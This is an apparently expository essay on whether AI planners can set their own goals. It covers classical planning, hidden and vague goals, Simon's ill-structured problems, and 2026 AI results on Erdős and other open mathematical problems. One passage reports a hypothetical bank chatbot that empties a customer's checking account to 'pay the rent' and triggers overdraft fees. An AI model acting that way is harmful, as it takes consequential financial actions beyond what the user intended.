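# Planning with an undetermined goal: whether AI systems can set and pursue open-ended objectives

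## What does a planner need, and what if the goal is missing?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. It is nearly as old as the field. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1963, took a starting state and a goal state and returned the steps between them. Most planning programs since then have also relied on a person to supply the goal.

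People do not always have a specific goal to give an AI system. They may leave part of what they mean unsaid or ask for "something useful", and some of the work they would most like to hand over, especially scientific research, partly involves deciding what to aim for. It is an open question whether AI systems can make that decision too. Mathematics offers an unusually clean test because solving a given problem is separate from deciding which problems are worth posing. It helps to look first at how a planning program uses a goal, since that shows what it cannot do without one.

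### The classical planning problem

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, give the standard definition. It starts from a state-transition system $\Sigma = (S, A, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is a finite set of states, each describing the situation at whatever level of detail matters, and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $\gamma$ returns the state $\gamma(s,a)$ that results from performing action $a$ in state $s$. Where $\gamma(s,a)$ has no value, the action is impossible in that state: a robot cannot put down what it is not holding. A planning problem adds a starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $S_g$:

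$$P = (\Sigma, s_0, S_g)$$

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It succeeds if each action is possible when its turn comes and if the last state belongs to $S_g$. The goal is therefore a test that returns yes or no for any state. The user writes down a few conditions rather than listing the goal states, and $S_g$ contains every state that meets those conditions. Actions can also have costs, so that a planner can prefer the plan with the lowest total cost among those that pass the goal test.

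For example, a robot is in room B of a building with three rooms, A, B and C, each with a door to the other two. A parcel is in A, and the user wants it in C. Nau (2025) models similar robots with three kinds of action in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for the same textbook, and these are enough here. The robot can move to an adjacent room, take an object in the same room if its gripper is empty, and put down an object it is carrying.

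| Step | Action | Robot is in | Parcel is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | B | A |
| 1 | Move to A | A | A |
| 2 | Take the parcel | A | the gripper |
| 3 | Move to C | C | the gripper |
| 4 | Put the parcel down | C | C |

The robot has three possible locations and the parcel has four, which makes twelve states. Three of them pass the test "the parcel is in C", since the test doesn't depend on the robot's location. No shorter plan reaches any of those three states.

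The triple includes no reason why the parcel belongs in C. In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) objects to the classical definition because the justification for the goal stays in the researcher's head, where the machine has no access to it. This hardly matters for delivering parcels, as long as somebody has justified the goal.

### Taking the goal away

Suppose the building, the parcel and the actions stay the same and only the goal changes. It may be hidden, vague, left to choice or absent. These cases are ordered from least missing to most to make them easier to explain, but planning researchers do not use this classification.

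A hidden goal already exists but hasn't been given to the robot. Here, the user wants the parcel in a particular room and hasn't said which. The planner can still find a plan for each room. The plan above works for C, a similar plan of four actions works for B, and the right plan for A is to do nothing because the parcel is already there. But the planner can't compute which of these plans achieves the user's goal. The obvious remedy is to ask the user. In an example from *SG-CoT* (2026), a framework for robot planning under ambiguity, a user wants a red block moved "away". The program asks where to, and the user names a green bowl.

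When a program can't ask what the goal is, it can try to infer it from what it observes, which researchers call goal recognition. In the usual formulation, set out in *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022), the program receives the starting conditions, the possible actions, a set of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and a sequence of observed actions. It outputs a probability for each candidate. For example, if someone picks up the first of two parcels in A and carries it into C, C becomes the more likely destination for both, because delivering to B would not require that detour. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds the condition that the candidate set includes the correct hidden goal. A correct answer therefore exists from the start, as it does in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions.

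Hidden goals are hard to handle in practice because users often believe they have stated them. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot immediately empties her checking account and triggers overdraft fees. They call a stated goal misaligned with the true one if some plan achieves the first but not the second. They built 500 such planning problems by deleting conditions from the robot's copy of the goal, then gave language models the user's own plan and asked for the full goal. None of the models asked a question. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found 88% of the goal conditions in one domain, but it named the complete set with nothing added in only 52% of that domain's problems, and in 12% in another. When the prompts told models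 to ask questions first, with another model playing the user, results improved greatly in some domains. The lack of questions is weaker evidence than it looks, since the original prompts requested an answer and the models were mid-sized. The gap between finding most of a goal and finding all of it matters more, because a plan that meets most of the conditions still fails.

"Tidy the building" fails in a different way. A planner could generate all twelve states and still not know where to stop, because for some of them no rule determines whether the building is tidy. For example, the goal doesn't specify whether a parcel on the floor of room A is untidy, or whether it would be tidier in C. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading what AI agents can do for their users, lists "organize the bookshelf" and "optimize the code" as requests where an agent should detect that this kind of information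 is missing. The user has not said whether to sort by genre or by author, or which aspect of the code to improve. More skill at carrying out tasks does not supply the missing information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a request can be ill-posed even when the assistant could execute every reasonable reading of it.

A loosely worded goal can still be precise. Ortiz (2000), in *Open-ended planning*, describes an office robot sent to fetch a pen, where any pen will do. The robot may set off before it knows which cabinet to open, but the goal is met exactly when it holds a pen. Similarly, a user who cares only about the result can write the single condition "the floor is clean" (an example from *Distill*, 2026) and let the robot choose the mop.

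It is harder to distinguish a vague goal from a hidden one. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) set a walking robot 15 tasks, such as locating "the barrel with the hazardous content". They model each instruction as having a latent set of goal states, which the robot must infer as it explores. The method's success rate came within 7 percentage points of that of an idealised oracle policy. Assuming a latent goal is reasonable for barrels, because a sign under a tarpaulin settles which one is hazardous, but it is less clearly reasonable for tidying. In a trial from *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, the instruction was to tidy up a desk, and the user explained that two mugs and two books should go into any wall cabinet. She may have wanted this all along, or she may have made it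 up because somebody asked, in which case there was nothing to infer until she spoke.

A user who tells a robot to "do something useful" has left the choice of goal to the robot, and asking her what she would find useful returns that choice to her. There are many candidate goals, since a goal is a set of states and even twelve states yield 4,095 different non-empty sets, but the planner cannot rank them. Action costs do not help, because a goal that the starting state already meets requires no actions, so a program that minimised cost over all possible goals would do nothing. The planner needs a selection criterion, a rule that scores the goals themselves, and the triple $(\Sigma, s_0, S_g)$ does not include one. Cox adds the missing step as a separate function, goal formulation, which takes a state and no goal and returns a goal for the planner. Research on goal reasoning tries to build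 such functions.

A planner with no goal either succeeds without acting or cannot succeed, depending on how the missing goal is represented. Nau defines the goal states as all the states that satisfy a list of conditions. If the list is empty, every state qualifies, so a plan with no actions succeeds. If instead the set of goal states is empty, no state qualifies, so no plan succeeds. The robot has no reason to go to room A in either case.

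### Undetermined, uncertain and unbounded

A goal is undetermined if nobody has fixed its test when planning begins, so the system must settle at least part of it. Uncertainty is a lack of information, such as which room the user has in mind or whether the door to C will open, and it can exist even when the test is definite. The classical definition excludes uncertainty about the world by assuming that every action has one predictable result, nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and the program always has the current state. Ghallab and colleagues relax these assumptions in much of their book, allowing unplanned events and actions with several possible outcomes, but the goal normally remains an input, and only one of roughly 550 pages covers goal reasoning.

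An unbounded goal is one that no state completes. "Make as much money as possible" replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. The score ranks any two bank balances, and no balance is high enough to count as done. Yet nothing about the goal is left for the system to settle, and a trading program can pursue it for years without making a single decision about what to want. (In the twelve-state building even a maximising goal would have an end, since a finite set of states always has a best member.)

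| Instruction | Has someone fixed the test? | Can any state complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Prove this theorem" | Yes | Yes |
| "Make as much money as possible" | Yes, as a score | No |
| "Prove something interesting by Friday" | No | Yes |
| "Do good mathematics" | No | No |

A planner can be uncertain about any of these. Someone trying to prove a particular theorem may not know whether she will find a proof, but she knows what would count as one. A system told to do good mathematics must first decide what counts as good, and even then no result will complete the task.

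### Final goals and subgoals

Planners already set goals of a sort. A planner can work backwards from the goal of having the parcel in room C. The only action that achieves this is putting the parcel down in C, which requires the robot to be in C with the parcel in its gripper. To get the parcel into its gripper, the robot must pick it up in A, so it must first be in A. Each of these conditions is a subgoal, which the system pursues because it helps achieve something else. Delivery is the final goal, which the system pursues for its own sake. The search derived the trip to room A from the final goal and the available actions, without anyone telling the robot to go there. If the user cancels the delivery, the robot no longer has a reason to make the trip.

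Finding subgoals can be hard. Suppose a program must stack block A on B and B on C, and C starts on top of A. If it completes either half of the tower before starting the other, it has to take the finished half apart. Planning algorithms have long handled such conflicts, which affect the order of the subgoals but not their purpose.

The same goal can be final for one party and a subgoal for another. In one of Cox's examples, a triangular block D goes on top of block A as the roof of a house. The builder wants the roof in order to keep the furniture beneath it dry. For a classical planner that receives only "put D on A", the roof is the final goal, because the furniture is not part of its problem. Cox wants systems to recognise the threat of rain, explain it and formulate the goal of a roof for themselves. That would be a real gain in independence, but protecting belongings would still be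 an end the system had not chosen. No one disputes that programs can set subgoals, but there is disagreement about whether a program can decide what its subgoals are for.

In *AI for Mathematics*, cognitive scientists Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction within mathematics, between planning for set goals and inventing new goals, problems and concepts. A student whose teacher has set her a problem plans for a set goal when she looks up definitions, tries examples, splits the problem into cases or looks for help. Mathematicians do these things too, but some also form the goal of inventing new mathematics. Zhang and colleagues ask how they do this but do not claim to know. Their position paper has no experiments and dates from a time when language models were still weak at mathematics. It describes those models as passive, in that each optimises an objective someone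 gave it in training and then answers the problem in front of it.

They do suggest that scarcity is one source of judgement about problems. A mathematician has limited time and memory, and mathematical communities generally avoid spending much effort on problems that people believe are out of reach. Such limits may teach people to choose well, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether designers should impose them on machines that calculate far faster and never tire. Ruling out hopeless problems, however, gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining problems to another.

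## Does an unsolved mathematical problem give the solver its goal?

Once somebody has chosen an open problem, a precisely stated question that nobody has answered, the solver seems to avoid most of the trouble caused by the missing goal in an instruction like "Tidy the building". The solver must produce a correct proof that the statement is true or a correct proof that it is false. In the classical definition, these proofs are the goal states, and other people can check whether a proof is correct without knowing how the solver found it.

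The statement still leaves out whether the conjecture is true, so the solver doesn't know whether a proof or a disproof exists. It also leaves out the form of the proof and the lemmas and definitions it needs, and finding those can be most of the work. These gaps might mean that the solver has to complete the goal for itself, or only that the goal is hard to reach. A problem that an AI system solved in 2026 helps to decide between these two interpretations, because the people involved published the prompt, the answer and their reflections on both.

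### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. With four points, at most five of the six pairs can be, which happens when the points form two equilateral triangles that share a side of length 1. The largest possible number of pairs is called $\nu(n)$, and the problem is to find how fast it grows with $n$. Points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

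Erdős improved on this by changing the scale of the grid. The steps (1,2), (2,1) and their mirror images, eight in all, have length $\sqrt5$. If the grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt5$, each point away from the edge has eight neighbours at distance 1. Using $\sqrt{65}$ instead gives 16 neighbours, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, and $\sqrt{1105}$ gives 32. These numbers are products of the primes 5, 13 and 17, which all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be bigger. Balancing the two effects gives $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c>0$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero, but very slowly, since $\log\log n$ is only about 5.4 when $n$ is $10^{100}$.

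There are also upper bounds. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, which keeps $\nu(n)$ below a constant times $n^{3/2}$, and in 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3. Erdős conjectured that his grid was essentially the best possible, so the true exponent would tend to 1. Most experts seem to have believed him. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had refuted the conjecture by constructing sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the earlier history, a shortened proof and a reflection by each of the nine mathematicians.

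The disproof extends the grid idea to larger number systems. A grid point $(a,b)$ corresponds to the complex number $a+bi$, where 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 as $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives steps of equal length. For example, $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$ both have length $\sqrt{65}$. With $t$ primes there are $2^t$ choices. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* replaces the grid with number systems of increasing degree, measured by $f$, in which each of the same $t$ primes splits into $f$ pairs, giving $2^{tf}$ choices without any larger primes.

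Some choices are lost because unique factorisation can fail in these systems, but the loss is at most a factor of $H^f$, where $H$ is a constant smaller than $2^t$. A point in such a system has $f$ complex coordinates, and after rescaling each step has length 1 in every one of them. The construction keeps only points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of the origin, then records the first coordinate of each, which gives $n$ points in the plane. With $\gamma = t\log 2-\log H$ and another constant $B$, the paper shows that

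$$n\le e^{Bf} \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(n)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,n\,e^{\gamma f/2}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,n^{1+\gamma/(2B)}.$$

The number of points and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially with $f$, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Existing theorems on infinite towers of number fields guarantee that suitable systems exist for arbitrarily large $f$. An explicit example in the mathematicians' version has an exponent only about $6\times10^{-38}$ above 1. Sawin (2026) soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.

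### What the solver had to decide

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the model did not choose this one. The prompt, which an AI system wrote, specifies nearly all of the goal. It defines the points, the distance and the growth rate, and it lists exactly two acceptable results: a proof of the upper bound or a proof that no such bound holds. It also rules out partial progress, though OpenAI notes that this rule doesn't reflect mathematical value, since any exponent below 4/3 would have been a major advance.

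The prompt contains no instructions on how to solve the problem, and the model's choices differed from those of the people who had worked on the problem or later simplified its proof.

| Choice | The model | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute? | Refute | Most tried to prove the bound |
| What changes as $n$ grows? | The number system, with fixed primes | Erdős varied the primes in one system; Tsimerman varied the system but bounded its degree |
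| How many primes? | Several, with one factor from each pair | Sawin needed only one, raised to high powers |
| Which towers of number fields? | Degrees growing by powers of 3 | Powers of 2, which simplify the notation |

The first choice, to look for a counterexample rather than a proof, may have mattered most. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. With only two options, that is one bit of information, but he values it at more than one bit because it would have surprised most people. He had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one a month earlier, but nobody had a particular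 reason to ask.

However, looking for a counterexample was not enough. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it a "very scary dynamic". Sawin explains that the route looked unpromising because, in any fixed number system, letting the points spread out gives Erdős's original bound again. That result does not suggest trying a sequence of systems.

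It is less clear how the model chose to attempt a refutation. Arul Shankar reports that a significant majority of its recorded thoughts were attempts at a counterexample, which he attributes to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. But according to Scientific American, outside experts saw only an edited version of its train of thought. OpenAI printed the model's final answer verbatim, so there is much better evidence of what it proved than of how it decided what to try.

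I think these were choices of subgoals rather than final goals. The prompt had already made a refutation one of the two acceptable results, so the model was still pursuing the goal it was given when it went against Erdős's belief. If the prompt had said only "prove the upper bound", a useful solver would have had to replace that goal, because no correct proof exists. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by accepting a proof or a disproof, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does for 68 open problems. The research system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) also chose subgoals, using its failed attempts to pick new directions while the question stayed the same. Its developers say it independently reached the central construction after 15 rounds of exploration.

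### Simon's argument that problems only look well structured

Herbert Simon, one of the designers of the General Problem Solver, thought that people overestimate how much structure a problem supplies. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six conditions that a problem meets to the extent that it is well structured:

1. There is a definite test for solutions, which a machine can apply.
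2. One "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might consider.
3. It can also represent every move the solver might consider, legal or not.
4. Any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its model of that world is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

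Proving a theorem in formal logic looks like an ideal example of a well-structured problem, and it meets the first condition if there is a mechanical proof checker. Simon doubts that it meets the next two, because a solver may want to consider expressions that break the rules of the logic, or work backwards from statements it hasn't yet proved. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because people also prove theorems by reasoning about the logic from outside, building models, and drawing analogies with other proofs. A problem that is hopeless in its original space may be easy in another one. If the solver can bring in these resources as it thinks of them, nobody has defined the whole problem in advance. Simon concludes that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers".

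The unit-distance problem supports him on the fourth condition. Erdős's question is about points and distances, but the answer came from algebraic number theory. The model's published reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." The theorems it needed were already in the literature, but nothing in the prompt pointed to them.

Simon thought machines could still handle such problems. His main example is an architect designing a house. The task brings to mind things to settle, such as the floor plan, the structure and the heating, and each of these brings up requirements of its own. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-defined subproblem, while the problem as a whole keeps changing. Simon argues that a program could do the same by alternating between ordinary problem solving and retrieval from a large memory. Gowers tentatively gives a similar account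 of the model's advantages, which he says are encyclopaedic knowledge and enough time to pursue statements that are probably false. This supports Simon's view, although it doesn't establish that the model works internally as he described.

Simon says that an architect starts designing a house with no definite criterion for a good design, so the house, unlike the conjecture, also fails the first condition. The architect adopts criteria during the work, and these change what would count as finishing. No lemma the model found could change what would count as resolving Erdős's conjecture. "Ill structured" therefore covers problems with no known route to a solution and problems with no definite test for one, and the unit-distance problem lacked only the route. Solving it is strong evidence that an AI system can find its own subgoals on an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence that the system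 could settle an undetermined goal.

Simon accepts that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems their structure, and he might reply that somebody had to formalise this problem before the model could start. He would be right, but people had done much of that work before the model saw the prompt.

### When the test and the question come apart

Even a definite test may not measure exactly what people wanted to know. Erdős originally asked how often a distance can occur. The conjecture proposed an answer, and the model showed that it was wrong, but the disproof doesn't answer the original question. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a gap remains between the new constructions and the upper bound of $n^{4/3}$.

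The prompt's version of the conjecture also differs from the one that carried a prize. In 1995 Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the claim that the exponent tends to 1. In the prompt's version, $\nu(n)$ stays below $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$, which is a stronger claim and so easier to refute. A construction with $n^{1+1/\sqrt{\log\log n}}$ unit distances would have refuted it for every $C$, but the exponent would still tend to 1, leaving the prize question open. The model's result refutes both versions.

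A program checks every step of a formal proof, which removes doubt about the reasoning but not about whether the formal statement matches the original problem. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison's statement of the refutation in the proof language Lean, specifies ordinary Euclidean distance rather than the "product sup-metric". Under the sup-metric, the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. Suppose half of $n$ points are in one column and half are in another column 1 unit to the right, all within a height of 1. Every point in the first column is then exactly 1 from every point in the second, which makes $n^2/4$ pairs, or 2,500 pairs for 100 points. If the formal statement used that distance, a few lines would "refute" the conjecture. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't answer Erdős's question.

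This matters more when people submit proofs in bulk. An 18-year-old engineering student in France launched the website Left to Solve on 26 November 2026. It lets people set their own AI agents to work on mathematical problems and checks the results in Lean. By 30 November it had recorded 2,616 problems as solved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*. The site has separate categories for known results, proofs that await review, and valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) warns against reading the total as thousands of confirmed breakthroughs. Neither outlet says how many entries each category contains, so we can't tell from the total how many of the intended questions now have answers.

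Some translation errors are easy to catch. *Formal Conjectures*, a repository of problem statements in Lean, invites short proofs and counterexamples that test its definitions. For unit distances, one could try to prove that four points in the plane can never all be 1 apart. The attempt fails if the definition mistakenly uses the sup-metric, under which the corners of a unit square are all 1 apart. But to choose a useful test, a person still has to know what the definition was supposed to mean.

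### Tasks without a test

A correct answer to the intended question can still leave out much of what people wanted from it. Bloom asks whether an AI-generated proof has taught us anything new about the problem, and his answer in this case is a qualified yes. The result shows that number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than people suspected. But a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample supplied none. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 Fields Medal winners raised a broader version of this concern in an open letter. They warned that using open problems as benchmarks could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

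Someone could ask for understanding directly, with a request such as "explain why Erdős's conjecture is false". The model's proof was already valid, but Alon and colleagues rewrote it around two lemmas, reduced the several primes to one and called the original treatment of the primes "unnecessarily subtle". A proof checker would accept both versions but couldn't rank them as explanations. Gowers's idea of counting hints might be adapted into a test that treats an explanation as good if it is short and lets an expert reconstruct the proof. Somebody would still have to choose the expert, since a number theorist and a geometer would need different things explained.

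"Find the right generalisation" is even harder to test. Alon and colleagues state one of their lemmas for a wider class of number systems than the theorem needs, partly to help readers who want to modify the method, but they note that the lemma in its current form is useful only for a narrower class. Sawin considered extending the method to three dimensions and to Erdős's related question about how few different distances $n$ points can determine, but found serious obstacles to both. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, he, Bloom and others had more success when they used similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. A proof checker can confirm that a generalisation is true, but it would also confirm endless trivial ones. To pick the right one, the solver needs a criterion, such as how many other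 problems the general version helps to solve, and the instruction doesn't provide one.

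## What have AI systems done with open problems that people chose for them?

The unit-distance problem that OpenAI's model solved came from a collection of Erdős problems, and this one success does not show how many of the others the model failed to solve. To judge such results, a reader needs to know who chose the problems, how many the system tried, what help it had, how people checked the answers and what the work cost. Announcements in 2026 rarely gave all five. The most complete accounts come from teams that set a list of problems in advance and reported the results for all of them.

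### Searching for formal proofs

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It starts from a file containing the definitions and the target theorem, with the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean lets a file compile with this placeholder in it, so a partial proof can be tested before it is complete. The simplest version of the system runs this loop:

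1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file. It can add lemmas and leave their proofs as "sorry". Markers show which parts of the file it may change, including a slot for whether the statement is true or false.
2. Lean compiles the file. If there is an error, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. After a number of turns the episode ends. If any "sorry" remains, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file.
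4. When no "sorry" remains, a separate program confirms that the theorem is still the original one and that the whole proof compiles.

For its main experiment, the team used a more elaborate version that can pass individual lemmas to AlphaProof, an older theorem prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. It also keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so a cheaper language model ranks these attempts by comparing their plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system builds more often on the higher-ranked ones.

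The team ran the elaborate version on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to the Formal Conjectures repository had written in Lean by then, allowing up to 3,000 episodes for each. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and experts on the team checked that each Lean statement matched the original question. The simple version later solved the same nine, though the elaborate version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones. The simple version's result is less impressive than it sounds because the team tried it only on problems they already knew were solvable.

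The second collection came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors record sequences and conjectures about them. The team had Gemini select 500 of 2,649 conjectures, looking for ones that were interesting, not famous and suited to automated proof. Of the 492 that remained after technical exclusions, the system proved 44. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms of the sequence. People then reviewed all 44 results.

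Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools and at most $50 for each conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%). Part of the improvement probably comes from newer models, since Opus 4.8 appeared about three months after the Gemini model that DeepMind had used. But most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, so this success rate is a poor guide to how the same models would do on famous ones. For 47% of the 492, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references.

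### A list of hard problems

Adamczewski then worked with Thomas Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős problems, on a much harder test. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the catalogue's 652 unsolved problems. He chose only conjectures whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. A program checked every submission against a fixed Lean statement.

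A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, spending $218 on one and $247 on the other. The other four models resolved none.

Astra also resolved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which was over the intended budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test measured its spending at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that turned out to cost about half as much. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. The third conjecture concerns a question from 1931 about sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum can never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes, if $n$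 is large enough.

Astra brought its total to five conjectures after further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings. Counting the original run, the work cost over $220,000, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed.

The requirement for a Lean proof probably makes these scores too low, because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. Translation can be a large project. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for formalising finished papers, reports 8,513 lines of Lean for one AI-generated proof about an Erdős problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the 18-page disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

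### Ten results from an unknown number of attempts

OpenAI's announcement of 1 August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, is harder to interpret. It presents "a selection of ten" results from an internal version of Astra, each of which resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. They include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, under which certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Two settle Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom count, along with the unit-distance problem, as famous in their fields.

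OpenAI says the model generated the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean version of each argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten arguments had yet been peer reviewed. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements correctly expressed the original problems.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, although Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took it as an upper limit for each. If it is a total, the average is about $200 per solution at Sol's prices and perhaps $400 at Astra's. Either way, the estimate excludes failures, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

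### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The underlying question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can break down in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

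The main dispute is over what help the model had. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), they also claimed that the company had spent about $15 million on computing. That figure is third-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. If it is roughly right, a very large number of computations must have run at once during the 88 hours, so the elapsed time is a poor measure of the cost.

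More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement saying the announcement was rushed and left no time to write up the result properly or cite earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the result as a controversial solution to one case of the problem. The result is best treated as a claim rather than an accepted theorem. Even a formal proof of the right statement could not show where the ideas came from.

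### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 "families" of related results. According to the company's account in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

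Even a small hint in a prompt, such as a suggestion to look for a counterexample, can be valuable. OpenAI printed the unit-distance prompt in full. This time it released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but not the prompts, according to Scientific American's reporting as relayed by IBTimes Australia. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the prompts included hints about the answer or the method.

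The best-known claim concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1, it is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of $s$. The points where it equals zero govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Leaving aside some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, all of them have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Earlier theorems kept the zeros away from the line where the real part is 1, but the margin shrank towards nothing higher up the line. The manuscript claims a margin of fixed width, with no zeros at all where the real part exceeds 7/8. A symmetry of the function would then confine the remaining zeros to real parts between 1/8 and 7/8.

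This result would be a major advance, though it falls well short of the Riemann hypothesis. The usual estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ would be off by at most about $x^{7/8}$, compared with about $x^{1/2}$ if the Riemann hypothesis is true. IBTimes Australia reported that mathematicians had not yet confirmed this result or the other headline claims. Those claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately.

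About 42% of the main results have a formal proof, according to repository figures that Infobae reported in November. Problems appeared among the others the day after the release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said an internal audit caught the sign error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

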